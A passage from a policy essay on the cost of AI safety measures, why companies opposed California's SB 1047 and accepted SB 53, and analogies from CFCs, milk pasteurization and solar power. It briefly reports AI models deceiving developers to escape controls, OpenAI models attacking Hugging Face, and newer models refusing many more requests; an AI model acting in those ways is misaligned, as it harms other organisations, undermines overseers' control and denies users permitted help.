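Developers can also remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. The strongest filter, a simple blocklist, removed 8.42 percent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 percent from a shorter final stage. The tax depends on how much useful ability the model loses, not on the share of documents removed, because a developer can replace those documents with others.

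Filtering the training data probably adds little computation. As a rough illustration, suppose the filter is a classifier with 150 million parameters. Reading a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes about 6, so filtering would add about 0.7 percent to the computation needed to train a model with about 7 billion parameters, and about 0.07 percent for a model ten times as large.

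The larger drawback of filtering training data is likely to be the knowledge the model loses. A model that never learned virology can't help a vaccine researcher, while Anthropic can switch off Fable 5's biology classifiers for researchers it has approved. A developer that relied on filtering would need a second, unfiltered model for those researchers. Filtering is more attractive for open-weight models, since users who download a model can remove an external classifier.

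Protecting a model's weights, or trained parameters, from theft requires guards, secure hardware and restrictions on the developer's own staff. Cotton-Barratt expects the necessary spending on this kind of problem to keep rising, especially as a stolen model becomes more valuable. These measures don't improve the answers customers get. The developer has a commercial reason to prevent its own losses from theft, but not to prevent the harm a thief might do to others.

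Thieves may not need a model's weights, because they can train a competing model on the original's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic also uses classifiers against distillation, and sends suspected attempts to a weaker model. Preventing theft can therefore increase refusals as well as security spending.

| Method | Measured cost or gain | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, 2022 | Capability loss below about 10 billion parameters, gain above | Ordinary users |
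| First Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% more computation; refusals up 0.38 percentage points | Potential victims of misuse |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | About 1% more computation on Opus 4.0; 0.05% of queries refused | Potential victims of misuse |
| Google's probe cascade, 2026 | About 1/50 of the cost of screening with Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | Potential victims of misuse |
| Fable 5 safeguards, June 2026 | Fewer than 5% of sessions affected; GPQA Diamond score 93.18% or 55.56%, depending on how refusals count | Potential victims of misuse |
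| Strong data filter, 2025 | 8.42% and 9.36% of documents removed in two training stages | Potential victims of misuse, including misuse of open-weight models |

### A strict test for negative cost

An alignment tax can be negative only relative to what developers currently know how to build. Safe systems are a subset of all possible systems, so the cheapest safe system of a given quality can't cost less than the cheapest system of that quality. If developers already knew every way to build a model, no alignment tax could be below zero. Enthusiasts for negative-cost methods often count any safety technique that comes with a better product, which is too generous.

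On a strict definition, a negative-cost method makes a system safer, and a developer with no interest in safety would still choose it over the other known uses of the same money, computing power and staff time. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* pointed out that a safety method that improves the model still carries a tax if the company could buy more capability by spending the money elsewhere.

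AE Studio, which does alignment research and wants more government support for neglected approaches, lists ten recent techniques as evidence that safety can improve performance. Aligner comes closest to being a true example. It is a small add-on model that corrects a larger model's answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. But running it on every answer takes computation that a developer might do better to use on the main model. Several of the other techniques mainly improve mathematics or planning. One trains models to criticize wrong solutions, and another has a model generate, combine and refine its own draft answers. A company might well adopt these for profit, but AE Studio's summaries give no evidence that they make a model harder to misuse or less likely to deceive its developers. AE Studio concedes that not every alignment technique will improve performance.

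A broader version of the argument holds that constraints are what make AI models valuable. A raw model can produce a much wider range of text than a finished one, but customers happily trade that range for reliability. They also have no use for a model that can make plans for a billion years from now. The argument is convincing where customers don't need the behavior that the constraint removes. It fails for virology or for finding flaws in software, where legitimate users want much the same help as attackers do. RLHF as a whole probably passes the strict test, but its harmlessness training may not. Classifiers fail it when the alternative is releasing the same model without them. They look better if the developer would otherwise hold the model back, as Anthropic says it did with the earlier Claude Mythos Preview until its safeguards were strong enough. Passing the test does not settle whether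 a method still needs a law.

### Failures that customers notice

A developer that prevents wrong answers, ruined spreadsheets and deleted files earns back what it spends, because customers notice these failures and can move to another supplier. Carmakers earn back the cost of reliable brakes in much the same way. But when a biology classifier stops a stranger from building a weapon, customers notice only the occasional refusal.

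The incentive is even weaker for accidents with very large damages, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a safeguard removes a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of harm. Its expected value to society is $100 million a year. To a company worth $100 billion that the accident would ruin, it is worth only $10 million a year. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, it is worth buying for society as a whole but not for a company that considers only its own losses.

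Companies do pay for some protection of this kind, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. They may care about the harm, or fear what a government would do after an accident. But a company that considers only profit will adopt a method for preventing rare catastrophes only if it is very cheap, though it may pay a lot for one that prevents everyday errors.

### The cost of inventing new methods

A safeguard that costs little to run may still have taken skilled people months to develop. AI could reduce that work. Language models already write training examples for classifiers and, in the system of Sharma and colleagues, generate new attacks to train against. To cover a new danger, developers can rewrite the constitution and generate new data. Even so, the biology update to Fable 5 took weeks and needed human experts to decide which questions were harmless.

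Cheaper research lowers the safety tax only if AI speeds up safety work more than capability work. Cotton-Barratt suspects that AI will speed up capability work more for a while, because progress in capability is easier to measure and tasks with clear measures are easier to automate. Classifiers are a favorable case for safety work, since developers can count blocked attacks and wrongful refusals. Methods for detecting whether a model is deceiving less capable supervisors are much harder to score, and they matter most around the peak he predicts.

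## Why AI companies opposed frontier safety bills

Premise 2 is that the cost of safety methods is a main reason companies oppose binding rules. California's SB 1047 is the best test of this, because companies and trade associations objected in writing while legislators were still amending the bill. Many cited cost, but they mostly meant the cost of lawyers, lawsuits and uncertainty, which safety research does little to reduce.

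### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to adopt a safety protocol, put cybersecurity safeguards in place and build in a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which also reviews SB 1047, the bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor and cloud companies to check whether customers meant to train a covered model.

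California's Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were, though members don't always share their trade group's view. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, set up a website opposing the bill. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, circulated a letter against it that more than 130 founders signed.

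Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended it several times. The most important changes came in mid-August 2024, when legislators removed a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to sue a developer before any harm occurred. Organizations that wrote in May were therefore objecting to a considerably harsher bill than those that wrote in late August.

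### Objections in the letters

Premise 2 implies that the organizations would not have raised many of their objections to SB 1047 if every safety method the bill called for had been free when they wrote their letters.

Cheaper safety methods would not have removed any of OpenAI's objections to SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on August 21, mainly because it thought the federal government should regulate frontier models. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It did not cite any compliance cost. Senator Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision (*Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). He was nearly right, although OpenAI did object to giving state agencies enforcement powers. It did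 not dispute the bill's safety duties.

Anthropic had already tried something close to what the bill required. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to testing each new generation of models and adding safeguards as they become more dangerous. In July, Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it had applied the policy to two major launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. It mainly objected that the state could sue over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred, even though nobody yet knew what an adequate plan was. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their own policy, but its first use still exposed many ambiguities. The company said it would support the bill only if legislators made a long list of changes.

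In May, ten trade associations complained about high compliance costs, which they attributed to regulatory uncertainty, in a letter published by one of them, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). For example, they could not tell how close a model had to come to a hazardous capability before the full duties applied. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for online businesses, also raised both compliance costs and doubt about which models the bill covered. By September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) was asking Newsom to veto the bill because of liability, customer checks and shutdown duties.

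Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed case about cost. It said that cybersecurity, testing procedures, annual reviews and outside audits would be expensive for a startup. The version of the bill it discussed also required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury, so it expected startups to need costly outside lawyers. It predicted that these lawyers would tell startups to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the think tank R Street, also counted the fees that would fund the new regulator as a cost.

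Meta focused on the lack of standards and the bill's effect on open-source release. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's complaint that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing in the bill. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but worried about its effect on open-source developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) shared that concern and also called the requirements premature. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, startups objected that the bill would have made a company partly responsible for what others built with its model, even though the company has little control over the model once someone else has downloaded it.

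| Objection | Raised by | Would a cheaper safety method have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm that others do with a model | SIIA, Andreessen Horowitz, R Street coalition | Partly. Fewer people would misuse the model, but the legal duty would remain |
| Duty to build in a full shutdown | Andreessen Horowitz, California Chamber of Commerce | Partly. A secure design would answer fears of hacking, but couldn't recall downloaded copies |
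| Harm to open-source release | Meta, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | No, unless the safeguard survived changes by users |
| Vague legal terms | NetChoice, SIIA, Andreessen Horowitz | No |
| No agreed safety tests | Meta, SIIA, Andreessen Horowitz | Only if regulators and rival companies also accepted it as valid |
| Compliance cost | NetChoice, R Street coalition, Andreessen Horowitz | Partly. Testing would cost less, but lawyers and state fees would not |
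| State instead of federal regulation | OpenAI, SIIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | No |
| Threat to startups | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Partly, for the same reason as compliance cost |

Of the companies' objections, the lack of agreed tests was the one that safety research could have done most to address. House Science Committee Democrats who opposed SB 1047 made the same objection. They called AI safety an unsolved technical challenge and said the standards and evaluations behind the bill were "significantly underdeveloped." Anthropic thought that enforcing rules before any harm had occurred might make sense in a mature industry with known best practices.

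This supports a version of the political argument in which researchers make tests more widely accepted rather than cheaper. To answer Meta's objection, they would have needed a test that competing companies, auditors and courts all accepted as a valid measure of danger. Such a test could help a bill pass even if it were expensive, but a cheap test would not help if only its inventor trusted it.

It is also easy to call a field immature, because nobody can say exactly when a field matures. Anthropic (2024) did give a timeframe, telling Newsom in a second letter on August 21, 2024, that prescriptive rules could make more sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. The expert panel recommended mandatory independent testing to Newsom in November 2026, within that period. If the legislature takes up the recommendation, companies will find it harder to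 object that the field is too young.

### Stated reasons and likely ones

A company writing to a governor will choose the objections most likely to persuade him, so the letters may not fully reflect the companies' motives. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth nonprofit that cosponsored SB 1047, told The Markup that companies were really worried about liability, because the tech industry wasn't used to it. Transformer suggested that large companies opposed the bill because it targeted them, although the public campaign emphasized startups. Both explanations are plausible, but neither source offered direct evidence of what executives thought.

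The August amendments are a better test because they reduced the burden while the companies were still taking positions. Anthropic judged the amended bill to be about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It now thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but it wasn't certain and did not formally endorse the bill. OpenAI announced its opposition after the same amendments. On August 23, the California Chamber of Commerce still maintained in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill.

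We can't tell from this whether the remaining opponents objected to any state rule or only to what was left in this bill, including audits, customer checks and liability. But the amendments are evidence against a simple version of premise 2, in which opposition falls steadily as the burden falls. They visibly changed the position of the one company that had published its conditions, while other opponents remained.

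Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 may not fully explain his decision either. His veto message criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers. He had also asked for rules based on evidence, and his expert group published its report before he signed SB 53. Still, it seems likely that SB 53's much lighter duties mattered more to him than the breadth of its coverage.

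### How SB 53 became cheaper

SB 53 was cheaper than SB 1047 because legislators required less of developers.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, with guidance from a state board | Developer writes, publishes and follows its own framework |
| Dangerous model | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release; large developers publish a summary of their risk assessment |
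| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Outside audit | Required | No duty |
| Cloud customers | Cloud companies must check them | No duty |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

None of these changes depended on a better safety method. SB 53, for instance, dropped the duty to shut down copies of a model on other people's computers; developers had not found a cheap way to do so. The largest measured saving also came too late to explain the changes. In 2026, after Newsom had signed SB 53, Anthropic's researchers published the classifiers that add about 1 percent to computation.

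SB 53, the lighter bill, met less resistance than SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet had opposed SB 1047 outright. They softened their position on SB 53 to "oppose unless amended," and Anthropic fully supported it. But the three associations still objected to many parts of the bill, including quarterly risk summaries, new whistleblower rules and a $1 million fine that could fall on a company for a paperwork error. They also wanted the law to cover smaller developers of powerful models, because those models could be just as risky. That would have made the law more expensive overall, so cost can't explain all of their objections.

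SB 53 includes three of Anthropic's July 2024 proposals. Anthropic wanted developers to publish safety plans whose content they chose themselves. It wanted the state, before any catastrophe occurred, to act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow their plans, or that misled the public about them. It also asked for developers to have 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours.

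But Anthropic had also wanted a developer to share liability if a catastrophe occurred and a poor safety plan had contributed to it. It called this liability, which was meant to make safety plans effective, the core of its proposal. SB 53 includes the less burdensome transparency requirements but has no equivalent liability provision. Anthropic wrote in its August letter that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and risk little more than public disapproval.

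### What a weak rule is worth

Anthropic supported SB 53 a year later, arguing that the law would formalize what Anthropic and several competitors were already doing. Without the law, it argued, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. A law that requires almost nothing new of its supporters can still be useful if it prevents those cutbacks.

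SB 53 only partly deters large developers from weakening their safety frameworks. They may do so at any time, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Competitors, journalists and legislators will therefore find out about the change, and a developer can't lawfully pretend to follow a stricter plan than it does. This is an improvement over voluntary commitments, but the law still allows every developer to cut back if each does so openly and gives a reason.

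Legislators also narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report. Under the final definition, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape controls can count without an injury, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. It is therefore unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report its models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, although the attack was serious enough for California's attorney general to sue under older laws.

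One defense of the compromise is that the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law at all. SB 53 created whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and legislators can add to both. New York also moved toward this lighter model when it weakened its RAISE Act, but Illinois then required outside audits in SB 315. The weaker laws therefore did not stop Illinois from passing a stronger one. It is unclear whether they made it easier to pass, since Illinois might have acted anyway.

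### The campaign for one national rule

Companies that fail to stop a state law can ask Congress or the courts to override it. An early attempt in Congress failed in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

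Two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then wrote a narrower proposal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their June draft. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and would bar states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would instead set a minimum and let stricter state laws stand.

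CCIA argues for preemption partly on the basis of cost. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers all state AI laws and relies on the association's own assumptions. It doesn't include what companies spend on safety methods, so cheaper methods wouldn't obviously change the argument. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, made a more modest case at a panel in December, where he raised the concern that inconsistent state definitions and requirements fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

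A Utah bill shows that low compliance costs can matter little in this dispute. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring safety plans and incident reports within 15 days, with the same computation and revenue thresholds as SB 53. His bill also required child protection plans for popular chatbots and gave whistleblowers a right to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. But in February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. The extra duties may explain some of the resistance, but if the White House had objected only to the bill's cost, it would presumably have asked for changes.

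Some in the industry also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE. Anthropic took the other side, announcing in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

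That $100 million is about 90 times what one developer would spend on its first year of RAISE paperwork, which is $1.1 million based on Rinehart's highest estimate. The comparison is rough, because the donors were trying to influence AI policy across the whole country. But it suggests that they worried much more about future laws than about the cost of complying with existing ones. If so, a cheaper safety method would reduce their opposition only if it also made future rules less threatening.

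### Why positions shifted in 2026

OpenAI's position had changed by September 2026. It supported California's two laws on AI auditors, which was easy because neither requires a developer to get an audit. On September 9 it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In 2024 it had also said it wanted federal regulation, but none of the three bills it cited in its SB 1047 letter as examples of its support would have set mandatory safety rules for developers. By OpenAI's own description, the bills would have backed a government safety institute, widened access to research computing and funded AI education.

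Cheaper safety methods probably explain little of this change. The clearest savings were in classifiers at Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic had favored some form of regulation since 2024. Safeguards also became more burdensome in one respect during 2026, when Anthropic's new models began refusing or diverting many more requests. OpenAI might have saved money without publicizing it, and a company might prefer not to admit that a rule had become inexpensive to follow. But there is no good evidence that falling costs changed OpenAI's position.

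A related and more convincing explanation is that the large developers had already done much of the work such laws require. By 2026 they had spent years writing safety frameworks and publishing test results, at first voluntarily and then under SB 53. A law requiring that work adds little cost for them and forces slower competitors to catch up. Anthropic said almost exactly this about SB 53. In that sense cost did affect company positions, but it fell because companies had already paid much of it, not necessarily because the methods became cheaper.

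The Hugging Face attack fits the timing of OpenAI's announcement better than any gradual change does. It took place in July, and OpenAI called for mandatory rules less than two months later. After its own models had attacked another company, OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that voluntary safeguards were enough. But the attack can't explain the earlier laws, because California and New York had already passed theirs, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

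Public opinion is harder to assess. Polls that Transformer cited in 2024 found that 77 percent of Californians supported SB 1047, but this support didn't win over the companies or prevent the veto. Voters may have come to care more since then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined AI with data centers, which people may oppose for reasons unrelated to safety, such as electricity prices. The election also came after OpenAI's announcement, though the company could have anticipated that voters would care more.

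OpenAI's 2024 letter already centered on the wish for a single national rule, so that wish can't by itself explain why the company changed its position two years later. But state laws made it more urgent. Before any state had a frontier law, companies that blocked a federal bill faced no rule. Now they would still face laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a mandatory national rule that replaced those laws could cost them less. On this reading, state legislation gave companies a reason to accept federal rules. The incident then helped determine when OpenAI publicly accepted them.

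A company can support a national rule without supporting a binding one. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce cited an earlier set of voluntary White House commitments as a reason to reject SB 1047, and companies could use the new accord the same way.

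Companies' reactions to a strict federal bill would show more clearly what they want. At the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections nationally. A company that mainly wants uniformity should find this acceptable, since it must already meet the strictest state's rules if it does business there. One that opposes Butler's proposal but supports a weaker national law probably also wants lighter duties.

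## When falling costs helped rules pass in other industries

Premise 3 is that weaker industry opposition helps binding rules pass. Frontier AI laws are too recent to test this, but chemicals, milk and electricity have longer records. In each industry, a safer or cleaner method became cheap and governments required it, but the cost did not always fall before the rules passed.

### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

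The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of ten companies $50 million and benefit each of 40 million residents by $20. The benefits total $800 million and the costs $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But every company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while few residents will spend an afternoon lobbying for $20, especially since they get the benefit whether or not they lobby.

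The political scientist James Q. Wilson called this pattern entrepreneurial politics in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He argued that such laws can pass, but usually need a politician or campaigner who can rouse the public, often after a scandal or disaster. He contrasted it with client politics, in which a few companies gain from a rule and the costs are spread so thinly that hardly anyone objects.

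A cheaper safety method can change this balance in three ways. First, it can reduce how much each opponent would lose if the rule passed. Suppose a company could spend $5 million on a campaign that makes the rule 20 percentage points less likely to pass. If the rule would cost the company $50 million, the campaign saves it $10 million on average, so it is worth running. If a cheaper method cuts the cost of the rule to $20 million, the campaign saves only $4 million on average, and a company that considers only this rule won't run it.

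A cheaper method can also divide an industry over a rule. If one company can comply for $10 million while its rivals must spend $50 million, the rule gives it a $40 million advantage over each of them, so it may support the rule. Finally, a cheaper method can create companies that sell the required equipment. These companies gain customers when the law passes, so they have a concentrated interest in passing it that the public lacks.

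The last two effects depend on some companies having the method and others not. If researchers publish a method that anyone can use for free, every company has less at stake, but none gains an advantage over its rivals or has much to sell.

### Ozone and DuPont

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these chemicals destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half (Sunstein 2007), and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential products. Pump sprays and other cheap substitutes were already available.

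The aerosol ban fits premise 3 well because the cheap method came before the rule. But a cheap substitute was not enough in Europe, where people could also buy pump sprays and the European Community still rejected similar measures. Sunstein points to a relatively indifferent public and the influence of producers, notably Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain.

Refrigeration and air conditioning were harder, because they needed new chemicals. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, changed its position on these uses several times. The table draws on the chronology in Smith (1998), DuPont's statements and press reports.

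| Date | DuPont's position on CFC limits | Its work on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Promises to stop production if credible evidence shows a threat to health | $3 million to $4 million a year |
| Early 1980s | Leads industry opposition to further limits | No spending |
| September 1986 | Supports a worldwide limit on emissions | Expects substitutes in about five years, given the right incentives |
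| September 1987 | Supports the Montreal Protocol, which requires a 50% cut by 1998 | Research budget still less than half the company's average, as a share of sales |
| March 4, 1988 | Tells senators that the evidence does not justify dramatic cuts | Promising compounds still face years of safety tests |
| March 24, 1988 | Announces a complete phaseout | Research budget rises to the company average during the year |
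| 1993 | Is phasing out production | More than $500 million invested so far |

Historians disagree about why DuPont changed sides. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives a mainly commercial explanation. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and the two main CFCs earned little. The substitutes were difficult to make, so DuPont would have fewer competitors and better margins. But DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and nobody would pay that while CFCs were legal. It therefore needed governments to create the market. It also feared that the United States would otherwise impose stricter rules of its own.

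Refrigerator buyers had little reason to object. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $9, or less than 2 percent. This was closer to what Wilson called client politics, because a few large producers gained and millions of buyers shared the cost.

DuPont's own explanation, given by Glas in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, was that its view had evolved with the best available evidence. The events of March 1988 partly support this. In the 20 days between the letter to senators and the phaseout announcement, the expected profits from substitutes did not change, but a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had effectively chosen substitutes in 1986, and that its officials knew the panel's findings would bring stricter rules sooner.

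The scientific explanation is weaker for 1986. DuPont said that September that current emissions posed no immediate danger and that large uncertainties would remain for years. But it also argued that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth, which was a scientific reason for a limit. The commercial explanation is more convincing for the first change of position, and the new evidence probably explains the timing of the second. Under either explanation, DuPont came to support regulation while the substitutes still cost much more than the product they would replace.

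### Whether the substitutes came before the treaty

According to some accounts, the Montreal Protocol succeeded because substitutes for CFCs were readily available. Sunstein argues that American producers had already begun looking for substitutes, and that the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which looked expensive for the United States and which American companies strongly opposed. The contrast supports the idea that expected cost affects whether a rule passes, but it covers only two treaties.

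In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2021) tested whether the substitutes came before the 1987 treaty. She counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and compared the counts with those for industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not rising. After the treaty, patents rose by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of about 135 and 180 percent.

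The number of patents rose gradually over several years after governments signed the treaty. Dugoua argues that if companies had already finished the research and kept it secret until the treaty made it valuable, they would have rushed to file patents as soon as governments signed, before a competitor did. Chemists had known of the main candidates for decades, but companies still had to learn how to produce them cheaply, check that they were safe and redesign equipment. In March 1988 a DuPont manager said that one promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

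Patents show how much research companies did, but not how far costs fell, and the evidence on costs is mixed. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared forecasts with later market prices. Forecasts from 1986 were much too high for two of the main CFCs and slightly too low for a third, while forecasts from 1988, after the treaty, appear to have been too low. These results only partly support the legislators who expected cheap substitutes. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* predicted that the phaseout would cost between $44.5 billion and $99.4 billion over a decade for American cooling alone.

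Most plausibly, producers first came to expect manageable costs, then governments signed a modest treaty, and then research made stricter limits possible. Many companies were already trying to sell alternatives when governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* describes a small Florida company, Petroferm, developing a solvent to replace CFCs. These sellers probably did more to help governments tighten the rules than to help them pass the first treaty.

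DuPont's example also shows that a company that supports a rule because it sells the required method may well oppose a later rule that demands something better. Some of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs, called HCFCs, still damaged ozone, though much less than CFCs did. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont argued that they were essential to the transition away from CFCs. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990.

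### Pasteurized milk

Raw milk once spread typhoid, tuberculosis and other diseases through American cities. Pasteurization, which heats milk long enough to kill the bacteria, was an established technique decades before most governments required it. In 1893 the merchant Nathan Straus began opening depots in New York that sold pasteurized milk to poor families at subsidized prices. Large dairies adopted the process because heated milk took longer to sour. A 1914 US Department of Agriculture study put the cost of pasteurizing at about a third of a cent per gallon, roughly 1 percent of the retail price.

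In 1908 Chicago became the first large American city to require pasteurization. Its ordinance let dairies sell raw milk only if the cows had passed a tuberculosis test. Farmers disliked the test because they could lose any animal that failed it. In 1911 the Illinois legislature barred cities from requiring the test, as the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode describe in *Arresting Contagion* (2015). Dealers did most of the work of pasteurization, and they could spread its small cost over many customers.

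Pasteurization and testing cows for tuberculosis addressed much of the same danger, but testing, which imposed large losses on an organized group, ran into much more political trouble. This contrast is better evidence for premise 3 than the success of pasteurization alone. But the remedies differed in more than cost, since pasteurization also killed typhoid bacteria, which no test for tuberculosis in cows could detect.

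Pasteurization divided the dairy industry too. Large dealers already owned the equipment, so a requirement hurt them less than it hurt small dealers and farmers who sold raw milk directly. Some doctors also opposed pasteurization because they thought heating would let careless dairies sell dirty milk. They preferred the much more expensive milk from inspected farms.

The cost of pasteurization was low before most of the laws passed, and it does not seem to have fallen because companies expected them. The low cost made the rule easier to defend but did not make it pass quickly. No state required pasteurization of all milk sold to the public until Michigan did in 1947, almost 40 years after Chicago acted. By 1947 many dairies had long been pasteurizing for commercial reasons or under city rules, so the state law mainly affected those that had not.

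### Wind and solar power

Wind and solar power became cheap largely because governments supported them while they were expensive. From 1991 Germany required utilities to buy renewable electricity at a favorable price, and in 2000 it guaranteed much higher payments for solar. Manufacturers built more factories and learned to make panels for less. The price of solar panels has fallen by about a fifth with each doubling of total production. The investment bank Lazard estimated that unsubsidized electricity from a large new solar plant in the United States cost $359 per megawatt-hour in 2009 and $40 in 2019.

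California's renewable electricity rules followed a similar sequence to the ozone treaties. A 2002 law required utilities to get 20 percent of their electricity from renewable sources by 2017. Legislators raised the target to 33 percent by 2020, then to 50 percent by 2030, and in 2018 to 60 percent by 2030. Most of the fall in solar panel costs came between the first law and the last. The early targets helped create the market that made panels cheaper, although California was only one of many buyers.

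*Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), by Jonas Meckling and colleagues, found that nearly two-thirds of the countries and states that had put a price on carbon emissions had earlier adopted policies that supported renewable energy. The paper argues that the earlier policies created a group of companies, investors and workers who then backed stricter climate rules. The order of events is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it, because a government whose voters care about the climate is likely to adopt both kinds of policy anyway.

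Opposition to clean energy laws continued as costs fell. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes describes how electric utilities and their allies fought to weaken state clean energy laws after the laws had passed. Ohio froze its renewable target in 2014. Cheap solar power competes with coal plants, so falling costs can give the plants' owners more reason to oppose these laws.

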